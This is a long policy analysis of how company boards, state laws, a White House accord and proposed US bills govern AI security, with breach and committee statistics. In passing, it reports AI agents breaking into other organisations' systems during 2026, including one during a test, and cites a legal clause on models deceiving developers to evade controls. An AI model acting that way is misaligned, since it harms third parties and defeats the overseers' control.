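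A company that has no such committee doesn't have to create one. The rule doesn't separately require companies to describe how they oversee AI, but an attack on an AI assistant is a cybersecurity threat like any other. Once a company decides that an incident is material to investors, it generally has four business days to disclose it. The SEC explained in 2023 that an accidental exposure of data can count as an incident, so a leak by an AI agent could count even if no attacker was involved.

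The SEC can therefore ask whether a company described its oversight truthfully. If the annual report named the audit committee, but the committee's papers had not mentioned security all year, the directors would have to explain the discrepancy. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that the SEC expects disclosures about AI to be tailored to the company and verifiable, and that nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies have identified AI as a material risk. A company that has disclosed this risk to investors would find it hard to argue that its directors had no reason to discuss AI.

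The rule applied to Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia in the autumn of 2026, but not yet to Anthropic or OpenAI, which were still private in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Sam Altman intended to delay OpenAI's listing until the company could make confident safety decisions. Once listed, either company would have to describe its board's oversight of cybersecurity every year and could face penalties for a false description.

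### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from internal use. The framework must also describe the governance practices that ensure staff follow it, but the company chooses which practices to use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

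One provision gives a board information it might not otherwise get. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee had reported misbehaving agents this way in May, the directors should have heard by August. They could not then have claimed ignorance, though this would have been too late to prevent OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face.

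Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. The break-in might count under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about each condition.

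New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Under both laws, an official can ask whether a company followed its published framework. A company could face a penalty for skipping a board committee's review of a dangerous test only if it had promised such reviews.

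### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump published the text, two pages including signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

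The text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
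2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" hears from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Oversight had concentrated on releases, a weakness that the summer had exposed, and the first layer addresses it by including training. The fourth layer is also well designed, because the committee hears from the people who run the controls as well as from executives. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A committee that received such warnings directly could have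 questioned the executives' decision.

But the layers have no deadlines, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering whether to do so.

### A norm or self-policing?

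Supporters can argue that the accord gives outsiders something definite to check. Stelling and colleagues had found that only two of the six signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, included board-level oversight of risk in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic had no designated committee. If the others keep their promise, several major AI companies will have a new governing body. Investors can ask each company who sits on the committee and which auditor reports to it. The signatures also make it harder for any of the six to argue later that a law requiring the same measures would be unworkable.

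A published promise may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. It would find it much harder to build a case against a company that had promised to appoint an auditor but had not yet done so, because that company would not have missed a deadline.

The accord at least has more value as a norm than the government's other voluntary arrangement, a framework for evaluating advanced models, because outsiders can't hold companies to terms they haven't read. Trump ordered the framework in June, and the White House announced in August that it was finished. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

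Critics can answer that companies will still judge themselves. Trump praised the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing", and Basu sums up its terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Each company chooses its own auditor. The layers do not require the company to publish the findings, and they do not explicitly give the committee a right to halt training or a release. The reported wording does not define "independent", which matters at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can therefore choose the directors.

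The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

OpenAI's embedded assessments support both sides. The company presented them as a way of meeting the accord, so the accord had some influence on its actions. But the accord's commitments are weaker than what Altman had already promised, and a company can use a weak common standard to justify retreating from its own stronger promise.

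On balance, the critics have the better argument for now. The accord describes a sensible structure, but a norm needs someone to notice when a company breaks it, and the accord gives nobody that job. The balance could shift quickly if each signatory published the names of its committee members and auditor, and the date of its first audit.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would replace voluntary promises with a federal regulator, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep enforcing its own.

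Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company's directors would have no fixed list of requirements to check before approving a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. A board would then have to be satisfied with the evidence before the company submitted it. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test.

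The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how a company handled a warning before any release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue for its losses, which would give directors a financial reason to ask what an agent could reach during testing. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

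## Why were these bodies only beginning to be established?

Boards of directors were slow to act on AI, then moved quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but in 2024 only 11% of the Fortune 100 companies that EY studied disclosed a board committee with responsibility for AI. A year later, 40% did. A good explanation has to account for the slow start, the rapid increase, and the many companies that still had no plans for a dedicated committee in 2026.

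Eight explanations are common. The order of events since ChatGPT helps in choosing among them, as does the history of the board committees that companies had to set up for ordinary cybersecurity a generation earlier.

### From ChatGPT to the first committees

| Date | Months after ChatGPT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | 2 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
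| August 2023 | 8 | OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, publishes its first list of the ten main risks in LLM applications, with prompt injection at the top |
| November 2023 | 12 | British and US cybersecurity agencies publish guidelines for developing AI systems securely |
| December 2023 | 13 | ISO/IEC 42001, the first AI management standard that auditors can certify, comes out |
| March 2024 | 16 | The White House budget office orders large federal agencies to convene AI governance boards |
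| Mid-2024 | About 18 | 11% of the Fortune 100 companies studied disclose a committee in charge of AI |
| July 2025 | 32 | 40% do |

By the end of 2023, companies could use a voluntary framework, a list of attacks, government advice and a certifiable standard. Most boards assigned AI security to a committee only after that, or never did.

They had noticed the risk by then. According to EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), 69% of the companies mentioned AI among their risk factors in 2024, when 11% disclosed a committee. Among the wider S&P 500, the share that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). These figures are weak evidence that directors were paying attention, because a lawyer can add a paragraph on AI to an annual report without any director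 discussing it. But ignorance of the risk cannot explain much of the delay after 2023.

### How long did cybersecurity take?

According to EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures* (2024), cyber risk had been a core item on the board agenda for a quarter of a century, or since about 1999. But when Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 703 directors of US-listed companies in 2008, only 36% reported that their board had any direct involvement in overseeing information security (Help Net Security's *Survey unveils major gap in the way CEOs manage cyber risks*). Just 8% said their board had a risk committee separate from the audit committee. The university recommended creating one, according to *Study looks at way US boards and CEOs manage risk* (2008).

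By 2010 the share of boards with such a committee had risen from 8% to 14%, but Network Computing reported that only about two-thirds of these committees oversaw privacy and security. That meant roughly 9% of all boards had a committee overseeing them. No respondent named computer or data security among the board's top three priorities.

EY's figures for the largest companies start in 2018.

| Year | At least one board committee oversees cybersecurity | The audit committee does |
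|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76% | 61% |
| 2019 | 81% | 62% |
| 2020 | 85% | 67% |
| 2021 | 87% | 68% |
| 2022 | 89% | 72% |
| 2023 | 92% | 77% |
| 2024 | 95% | 81% |
| 2025 | 96% | 78% |

The even years come from EY's 2024 study and the odd years from its 2025 study. The studies cover slightly different companies, so a change of a point or two between neighbouring years means little.

If 1999 is the right starting point, it took about nine years for 36% of boards to have some involvement in cybersecurity, 19 years for 76% of the largest companies to assign it to a board committee, and 26 years for 96% to do so. For AI, 40% of the largest companies had done so less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the 2008 survey counted any involvement, which is easier to achieve than committee oversight, but also covered smaller companies, which tend to be slower.

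The recent figures are easier to compare, but percentage points would exaggerate AI's relative growth, because cybersecurity's share started at 76% and had little room to rise. Odds, the number of companies with a committee divided by the number without one, avoid this problem. For cybersecurity, the odds rose from 3.2 in 2018 (76/24) to 24 in 2025 (96/4), an average increase of about a third each year. For AI, they rose from 0.12 (11/89) to 0.67 (40/60) in a single year, more than a fivefold increase. The AI increase rests on about 23 additional companies, some of which had probably been overseeing AI before they disclosed it. Even so, committee oversight is clearly spreading faster for AI than it did for cybersecurity.

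Existing cybersecurity oversight is probably part of the reason. By 2024 nearly every large company had a committee that was used to hearing about technical risk and a security chief who reported to it, so boards could assign AI to that committee instead of creating a new one.

The explanations follow in order of fit, with the best first.

### Existing committees looked good enough

Boards seem to have thought their audit and risk committees could handle AI, so they widened those committees' duties and created few new ones. Most S&P 500 boards that assigned technology oversight expanded existing committees, usually audit, according to Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026). One insurance company gave technology risk to its audit and risk committee, investments in digital transformation to its finance committee, and technology acquisitions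 to its corporate development committee.

Cybersecurity oversight followed the same pattern. In EY's study of Fortune 100 companies, 9% assigned it to a technology committee in 2018 and 11% did in 2025, a difference of about two companies. Almost all the growth came from committees that already existed for other purposes. Most companies therefore never created a separate body for cybersecurity, which matters to anyone citing the 96% figure as a model for AI.

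This is the basis of the dissenting view, that the small number of AI committees is sensible and there is no "late start" to explain, because a separate committee would mostly duplicate the work of the one that already handles security. There may also be more bodies below board level than the board figures suggest. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by Sedgwick, a claims administration company, in which 70% of Fortune 500 executives said their companies had AI risk committees and 41% said they had a dedicated AI governance team. The article does not indicate how much power those committees have, and only 14% of the executives called their companies fully ready to deploy AI. But if the 70% figure is roughly right, the delay was mostly on boards of directors.

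The main evidence against the dissenting view comes from audit committees. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition* surveyed close to 250 members, and 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. Among audit partners, the accountants who work with these committees, 57% named AI governance as one of the committees' biggest challenges, while 51% named cybersecurity (Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026)). The committees may have accepted the job before they were able to do it. But a new AI committee would probably also call its work "emerging" in its first year, and neither survey compares audit committees with separate AI committees.

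### What would separate good sense from neglect?

A company that has sensibly left AI security to an existing committee should be able to produce a charter or minute that assigns the subject, dated reports from the people who run the systems, and a decision that changed because of a report. A company that has neglected the subject will have none of these, or only a charter. Counting separate AI security committees doesn't distinguish the two companies, because neither has one.

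Public filings provide partial evidence of how boards oversaw AI. In 2025, 40% of the companies EY studied disclosed a committee in charge of AI, but only 16% described how management reported to the board or the committee on AI, and 9% gave any indication of how often. At most 13 of the 32 companies that disclosed a committee, or about 40%, also described the reporting. Disclosure about cybersecurity was more complete at a comparable point in the records. In 2019, 81% disclosed a committee and 57% described the reporting, so the second figure was about 70% of the first.

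This points slightly towards neglect. By 2019 boards had been dealing with cybersecurity for twenty years, and AI committees were mostly a year old. The reports may also exist, with the lawyers having seen no need to mention them. The remaining 60% of companies are even harder to judge. Nearly all of them had a cybersecurity committee, which may treat an attack on an AI assistant as part of its ordinary work, so the company might reasonably disclose nothing about AI. Or nobody may have raised the issue, and the filings look the same in either case.

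Board agendas and minutes would settle most of this, but companies don't publish them. A survey could provide similar evidence by asking companies without an AI committee when a board committee last received a report on what their AI systems can access, and what the committee did in response.

### Boards work to a yearly calendar

Companies adopted generative AI without waiting for their boards to meet. Directors serve part-time and meet only periodically, as Jørgensen notes. EY's 2024 study reported that 93% of companies used generative AI in some way, and its 2025 study cites a survey in which 58% of US employees admitted to giving sensitive company information to LLMs.

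Many boards review their committees' duties once a year, around the annual meeting in spring. Spring 2023 came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so most companies had their first realistic chance to change those duties in 2024 and their second in 2025. If this schedule caused the delay, annual filings should show a jump in board action after a year or two, and executives should have acted sooner. The dates fit well, and executive posts such as head of AI security did spread faster than board committees.

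The yearly board calendar accounts for a delay of about two years. The rest must have another cause, because nearly half of the companies in Hinton's article had no plans for a board committee on responsible AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Boards also keep to the calendar only when nobody thinks a matter is urgent. Directors can call a special meeting within days, and often do when hackers have stolen customers' data or a rival makes a takeover bid.

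### No rule compelled most companies

Most of the largest companies had a committee overseeing cybersecurity before any law could have prompted them to create one. When the US securities regulator's rule on disclosing cybersecurity oversight took effect in December 2023, 92% of the companies in EY's study already disclosed such a committee. Guidance on cybersecurity disclosure from as early as 2011 had put companies under some pressure, but no one had ordered them to set up a committee. The rise in AI committees from 11% to 40% also happened without a general mandate.

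The 2023 rule led companies to disclose more detail. The share that disclosed using an independent outside adviser on cybersecurity rose from 43% in 2023 to 87% in 2024, and the share that disclosed rehearsing for attacks rose from 13% to 47%. But the share with a committee rose by three percentage points over the same year. NACD, the US association of company directors, notes that some kinds of disclosure were already consistent before the rule, while others grew sharply.

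At large companies, pressure from investors may have substituted for a rule. Bew and Hynes (2026), in *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures*, attribute the growth in voluntary disclosure to demand from investors and other stakeholders, and quote the asset manager BlackRock, which regularly questions boards about data security. AI came up in shareholder engagement at 21% of Fortune 100 companies in 2025, up from 11%. A company with $500 million in revenue gets fewer such questions, so the lack of a rule may matter more there. That would fit with AI committees being less common at smaller companies, although these companies also have fewer directors to serve on them.

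Two other comparisons suggest that rules lead organisations to set up these bodies. An order required the federal agencies to convene their AI governance boards. And banks and other financial firms, which supervisors watch closely, had more board committees for risk and technology than any other sector in both 2012 and 2015, according to Palo Alto Networks, a security company. But banks are also where thieves can steal money most directly, so supervision may not be the main cause. Nobody has the data to say how much difference a rule would make for small and medium-sized companies.

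### Competition rewarded early deployment

Managers who wait for a committee may lose customers to faster rivals. *Audit partners concerned about AI risks* (Cohn, 2026) reports that audit partners in a July 2026 Center for Audit Quality survey ranked technology disruption and competitive pressure from AI among the top risks facing companies. The partners were ranking risks to companies, so the survey isn't direct evidence of why boards had no committee.

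Competitive pressure alone does not explain which organisations created governing bodies first. OpenAI, which was competing as hard as anyone, announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, before most of the Fortune 100 had assigned AI to any committee. US federal agencies, which have no competitors, convened boards under orders. Competition may still have slowed frontier developers, but they also face larger risks and more public scrutiny, which could outweigh its effect.

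Competition better explains how companies treat a governance body once it exists than why it was formed late. A hurried company can set up a committee and then work around it, and EY's September survey found many cases of companies bypassing their own governance. Testing whether competition also delays committees would require comparing when they were formed in industries with more and less pressure to adopt AI, and no such comparison seems to exist.

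### Executives claimed or avoided ownership

AI concerns the heads of security, technology, data, legal and every department that uses it. They might fight over who controls it, or each might hope that another will take the blame. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that without a clear owner for AI risk, a chief information security officer (CISO) could be blamed for incidents they had no power to prevent.

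Companies with $10 billion or more in revenue were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have a board committee on responsible AI, even though disputes of this kind should be worst at large companies, which have the most executives who could claim responsibility. The share of CISOs who reported no single accountable executive was about the same at companies of every size, and it was too small to explain why roughly nine in ten companies did not have such a committee fully in place.

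Large companies have more of every kind of committee, so company size could hide a real effect of disputes. The published figures don't show whether companies without an accountable executive are less likely to have a committee than others of the same size. Companies without such an executive might even be more likely to have a committee, since a CISO who fears taking the blame alone has good reason to ask for a group to share the decision.

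It may matter more when companies ask who owns an AI project. Richard Marcus, the CISO of AuditBoard, which sells risk management software, told Cybersecurity Dive that early AI pilots "tend to run fast and loose", and that confidence dips and decisions slow down once people ask who is accountable. On this account, people don't argue over who owns a pilot because nobody thinks it needs an owner, and the argument begins when the project is already in use.

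### Few people understood the systems

Directors lack knowledge of AI. Only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in it in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021, according to the Conference Board. Over the same period, disclosed expertise in cybersecurity rose from 15% to 27%. Hodge reports that directors don't understand how AI works or creates value. In the *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026), boards expect keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their most significant challenge.

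But a lack of expertise does not seem to have held committees back, because committees grew without a matching growth in expertise. AI committees at the largest companies almost quadrupled in a year when AI expertise on S&P 500 boards barely changed. In 2024, 23% of Fortune 100 companies had a director whose biography cited AI, but only 11% had a committee in charge of it, so some boards with a claim to expertise had not assigned the work to a committee. Cybersecurity committees also became common well before cybersecurity experts did. In 2018, 76% of companies disclosed a committee in charge of cybersecurity, while 34% disclosed a director whose biography cited it.

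In Deloitte's survey, 70% of audit committee members named technology, including AI, as the skill that would most improve their committee. Boards evidently create committees before learning the subject, so a lack of expertise explains weak oversight better than it explains missing committees.

There is less evidence about security staff. Microsoft's slow repair of EchoLeak suggests that even specialists had to learn about prompt injection. A security chief who doesn't understand prompt injection is unlikely to ask the board to set up a body to deal with it, though no survey has measured how often a lack of understanding kept security chiefs from asking.

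### Standards came late

Detailed instructions for securing LLMs came late, although general AI standards did not. NIST published its framework two months after ChatGPT came out, but had been working on it since 2021 and wrote it for all kinds of AI. Its supplement on generative AI followed only in July 2024, and its profile on AI and cybersecurity was still a draft in late 2026.

Boards did not need standards to form a committee. In 2018, 76% of the companies in EY's study had a committee for cybersecurity, but just 2% disclosed that they followed an external framework, even though NIST had published one in 2014. For AI, too, fewer companies disclosed using frameworks than had a committee, though the gap was smaller. In 2025, 25% disclosed that they used AI frameworks, principles or guidelines of any sort. Since none of the main AI standards requires a committee, publishing them earlier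 would not have forced any company to create one. Gaps in the standards probably did more to leave new committees unsure what to ask for than to delay their creation.

### Political change removed public bodies

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its AI board and its cyber investigation board in January 2025. The change of government almost fully explains what happened to those two bodies, but it is the weakest explanation for what companies did. Large companies reported their sharpest rise in board oversight of AI in filings made in the months just before and after the dismissals, up to July 2025. If companies had been following the government's lead, the share reporting such oversight should have stalled.

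The new administration did not reject every public body for AI security either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the same department to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information on threats to AI. It is harder to know whether the closures did any harm. If the AI board had continued, it might have persuaded some water and power companies to decide who was responsible for the AI they were installing. Those companies hardly appear in the figures on the Fortune 100, so the figures would not show any harm to them.

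## Do such bodies make AI systems more secure?

The late start matters only if governing bodies reduce harm, and nobody has yet shown that they do so for AI. People who say that AI governance works may mean that organisations with it feel readier, have more controls, or suffer less harm. Surveys give some support to the first two claims. The evidence on harm is conflicting and comes almost entirely from older board committees for technology and cybersecurity.

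### Feeling ready and having controls

In the summer of 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes secure cloud computing, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals about AI. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. According to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, about a quarter of the respondents' organisations had comprehensive AI security governance, while the rest had partial guidelines or were still writing their policies. Those with comprehensive governance were more confident that they could protect their AI systems.

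The published summaries don't give confidence figures for each group, so the size of the difference is unknown. Of all respondents, 73% were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025).

Directors' confidence in their oversight is also poor evidence of security. Lowry, Vance and Vance (2025), in *Inexpert Supervision*, interviewed 20 company directors and 18 security executives and consultants about how boards oversee cybersecurity. Directors without expertise thought they were doing an adequate job, but expert directors and the executives and consultants who brief boards disagreed.

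The evidence on controls is a little better. Among surveyed organisations with comprehensive policies, 65% were already training staff on AI tools and 70% had tried using AI in their security work. The second figure was 43% for organisations with partial guidelines and 39% for those still writing policies. However, these security figures cover the use of AI to catch intruders, which does not protect the AI itself.

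Organisations with comprehensive policies were also more likely to be early adopters of AI agents (46%, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still developing policies). Supporters of governance can take this as a sign that it doesn't hold a business back. But the best-governed organisations had therefore taken on more risk, and their extra controls may only offset it. Companies may also have written policies because they planned to use agents. Some organisations with a comprehensive policy may have no committee.

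### What IBM's breach studies can show

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out a yearly study of data breaches sponsored by IBM. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of them (about 78) had a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% (about 76) lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model and its data. In the whole sample, 63% had no finished AI governance policy. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) divides these into 41% with no policy and 22% still developing one.

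The 97% figure proves little without the rate among organisations that were not breached. If 97% of those also lacked access controls, the figure would not show any benefit from having them. If only 60% lacked them, the odds of lacking them would be about 32 to 1 in the breached group and 1.5 to 1 in the other, a very strong association. The published figure is compatible with both cases. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's report as saying that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached", but a study of breached organisations alone cannot establish that.

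The 2026 edition, published in July, allows a rough comparison of organisations with and without AI access controls. It covered 602 breached organisations, and 21% of them (about 126) had a security incident involving an AI model or application. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, while 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about 241 organisations had them and 10 of those (4%) had an AI-related breach, compared with 116 (32%) of the 361 without them.

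That is a large difference, but it could be inflated. "Proper" controls may be a stricter standard than any controls at all, and an organisation that has just lost data through its AI system will be quick to call its controls inadequate. The comparison could also be biased the other way, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so companies whose controls helped them avoid breaches are missing. Emerging Europe adds that the answers are self-reported, the sample is not a statistical one, and IBM sells security products of the kind the findings favour.

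The comparison is still the best evidence in either edition that access controls protect AI systems. It is weaker evidence that governing bodies do, because a competent CISO can impose access controls without a committee. A better test would compare breach rates at organisations with and without a strict approval process for AI, but IBM's published findings don't include that comparison.

Between the two editions, the share of organisations with a finished AI policy fell from 37% to 32%, and the share with a strict approval process fell from 45% to 38%, while AI incidents rose. The declines may not explain the rise in incidents, because each edition covers different organisations and companies probably had more AI systems to attack in the second year. The share with no policy also fell, from 41% to 35%, because more organisations were writing one.

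The most common AI incidents in 2026 were misconfigured cloud services and compromised connected software, at 27% each. A committee that focused only on prompt injection would miss these more familiar problems, though prompt injection incidents were among the most expensive, averaging $5.89 million.

### How a safer firm can look worse

Even a study that included unbreached organisations could count only the breaches that someone noticed. Suppose two firms run similar AI systems for a year, and only one has a governing body, which has paid for better monitoring. That firm could record more breaches than the other because it detects more of them, even if its systems are no less secure.

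| | Governed firm | Ungoverned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 8 | 10 |
| Share that the firm detects | 60% | 30% |
| Incidents it reports, on average | 4.8 | 3 |
| Incidents nobody notices, on average | 3.2 | 7 |

The governed firm has fewer incidents than the other firm but reports 60% more, so a researcher who counted reports would conclude that governance makes firms less secure. The governed firm would report fewer incidents than the other firm only if it had fewer than 5, half the other firm's true total.

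Detecting a leak is valuable in itself, because someone can then stop it. If an incident costs £50,000 when the firm detects it and £200,000 when it doesn't, the governed firm loses £880,000 in the year and the ungoverned firm £1.55 million. The number of reports doesn't reflect these losses. Any ranking of the AI developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 has the same problem, since a developer that searched its logs more thoroughly would have had more to disclose.

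### Board technology committees and breaches

Board technology committees have existed long enough for researchers to compare them with breach records. Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (2016) found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. The link held mainly for young committees and for attacks by outsiders. New committees may uncover problems that nobody had looked for, or companies may create committees when they are already in trouble.

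*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) covered 9,633 company-years (one company observed for one year) among large and mid-sized US companies between 2005 and 2013. In 230 of these, the company had a technology committee. About five of the 127 reported breaches were at companies with a committee, a rate of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.3% at companies without one. After adjustment for size, debt and other differences, the odds of a reported breach were almost three times as high at companies with a committee.

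Five breaches are too few to support a firm conclusion. If two of them had happened at companies without a committee, the unadjusted rates would have been equal. The study would have needed about 1,600 company-years with a committee, seven times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the breach rate. It also shares an author and a source of breach data with the 2016 study, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

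Haislip and colleagues interpret the higher rate as better detection and reporting. They also found that companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer breaches, which they interpreted as better prevention. They had predicted both results. But the number of reported breaches alone can't show whether a committee finds more breaches or allows more. They acknowledge that companies with committees may simply suffer more breaches.

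*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation, is a much larger study that separates lasting differences between companies from changes over time. It covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 breaches. In a simple comparison between companies, most forms of technical oversight were associated with more breaches. Frank suspects that companies often add oversight after an attack. Similarly, research summarised by the American Accounting Association found that companies responded to cyber risk by strengthening their audit committees' oversight of IT.

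Frank then used a fixed-effects method, which essentially compares each company with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between companies, such as industry, drop out. Companies tended to have fewer breaches in years when they had a cybersecurity committee. This is the most favourable result for committees in the research on breach rates, but it could appear even if committees did nothing. Suppose a company suffers a breach in 2012 and sets up a committee in 2013 because of it. Its years without a committee then include at least one breach, and its later years may include none. To rule this out, researchers would have to look separately at companies that created committees for reasons other than a breach.

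Speed of detection is a more promising measure than the number of breaches. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) found that, among listed companies that had breaches between 2010 and 2021, those with a technology committee identified them faster. The results are preliminary, and the companies with committees may have had better security staff to begin with. If the effect is real, it could save companies a lot of money, since breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million in IBM's 2026 study, against $4.32 million for shorter ones.

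Outside measurements avoid the reporting problem. Bitsight, a security company, rates other companies from 250 to 900 on weaknesses it can observe from the internet. Bitsight and Diligent, which sells software to boards, compared these ratings with board structures at 4,149 companies in seven countries. *Companies With Advanced Cybersecurity Performance Deliver Nearly Four Times’ Higher Shareholder Return* reports a median rating of 730 for companies with a specialised risk committee and 720 for those with only an audit committee. Companies with neither did much worse, at 650.

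The 10-point difference between companies with a specialised committee and those with an audit committee is the smallest the scale can show. It supports leaving AI security with an audit committee that has time for it. The gap for companies with neither is harder to interpret, because Frimpong, Schindlinger and Vadala averaged the ratings in each group without adjusting for company size, industry or country. Many Japanese companies, for example, have statutory auditors instead of an audit committee, so the gap may partly reflect differences between countries. The researchers also assumed that the audit committee handled cybersecurity wherever they found no specialised committee.

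### Does expertise matter more than the committee?

In the same data, companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit or risk committee had an average rating of 700, compared with 580 for companies whose expert sat on the board but on neither committee. An expert may be of little use without a seat in the group that does the work, though these averages were again not adjusted for other differences between the companies.

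*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a working paper on US listed companies from 2010 to 2021, found that companies with a larger share of directors who had an IT degree suffered fewer breaches, especially from phishing, misconfigured systems and unauthorised access. Their breaches also exposed fewer records and cost less. Safer companies might attract such directors, so the paper uses differences in the local supply of IT-trained directors after states passed breach disclosure laws. This is a serious attempt to isolate cause and effect, but the laws may also have changed which breaches companies disclosed.

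The interviews by Lowry and colleagues suggest how expertise might help. Boards with and without experts did much the same things, such as setting aside meeting time for the CISO's report and asking questions about it. Non-experts often asked "How are we doing?" or, after an attack in the news, whether it could happen to them. Some relied on the CISO they were overseeing to teach them how to do so. Non-experts were also less able to notice when a report left out bad news.

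*Where Are We on Cyber?* (2025), another interview study, found that directors often avoid the right questions because they fear looking like IT novices. Its proposed remedies include standing risk and audit committees, along with industry benchmarks from public agencies. With a benchmark, a director without technical training could ask, for example, why the company takes three times as long as its competitors to revoke an agent's access.

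These findings are about cybersecurity in general, and AI might be harder to oversee because even fewer directors understand it. Still, the findings suggest that two companies with identical charters and agendas can get very different oversight.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Two advisory boards failed in public. Neither dealt mainly with security, but the company could ignore both of them, and an advisory board on AI security would have the same weakness.

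On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council on AI questions such as facial recognition and fairness. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. Time reported that within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google's staff were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They accused her of hostile statements about immigrants, gay people and transgender people. Google ended the council on 4 April. It had never held a formal meeting, according to VentureBeat's *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week*.

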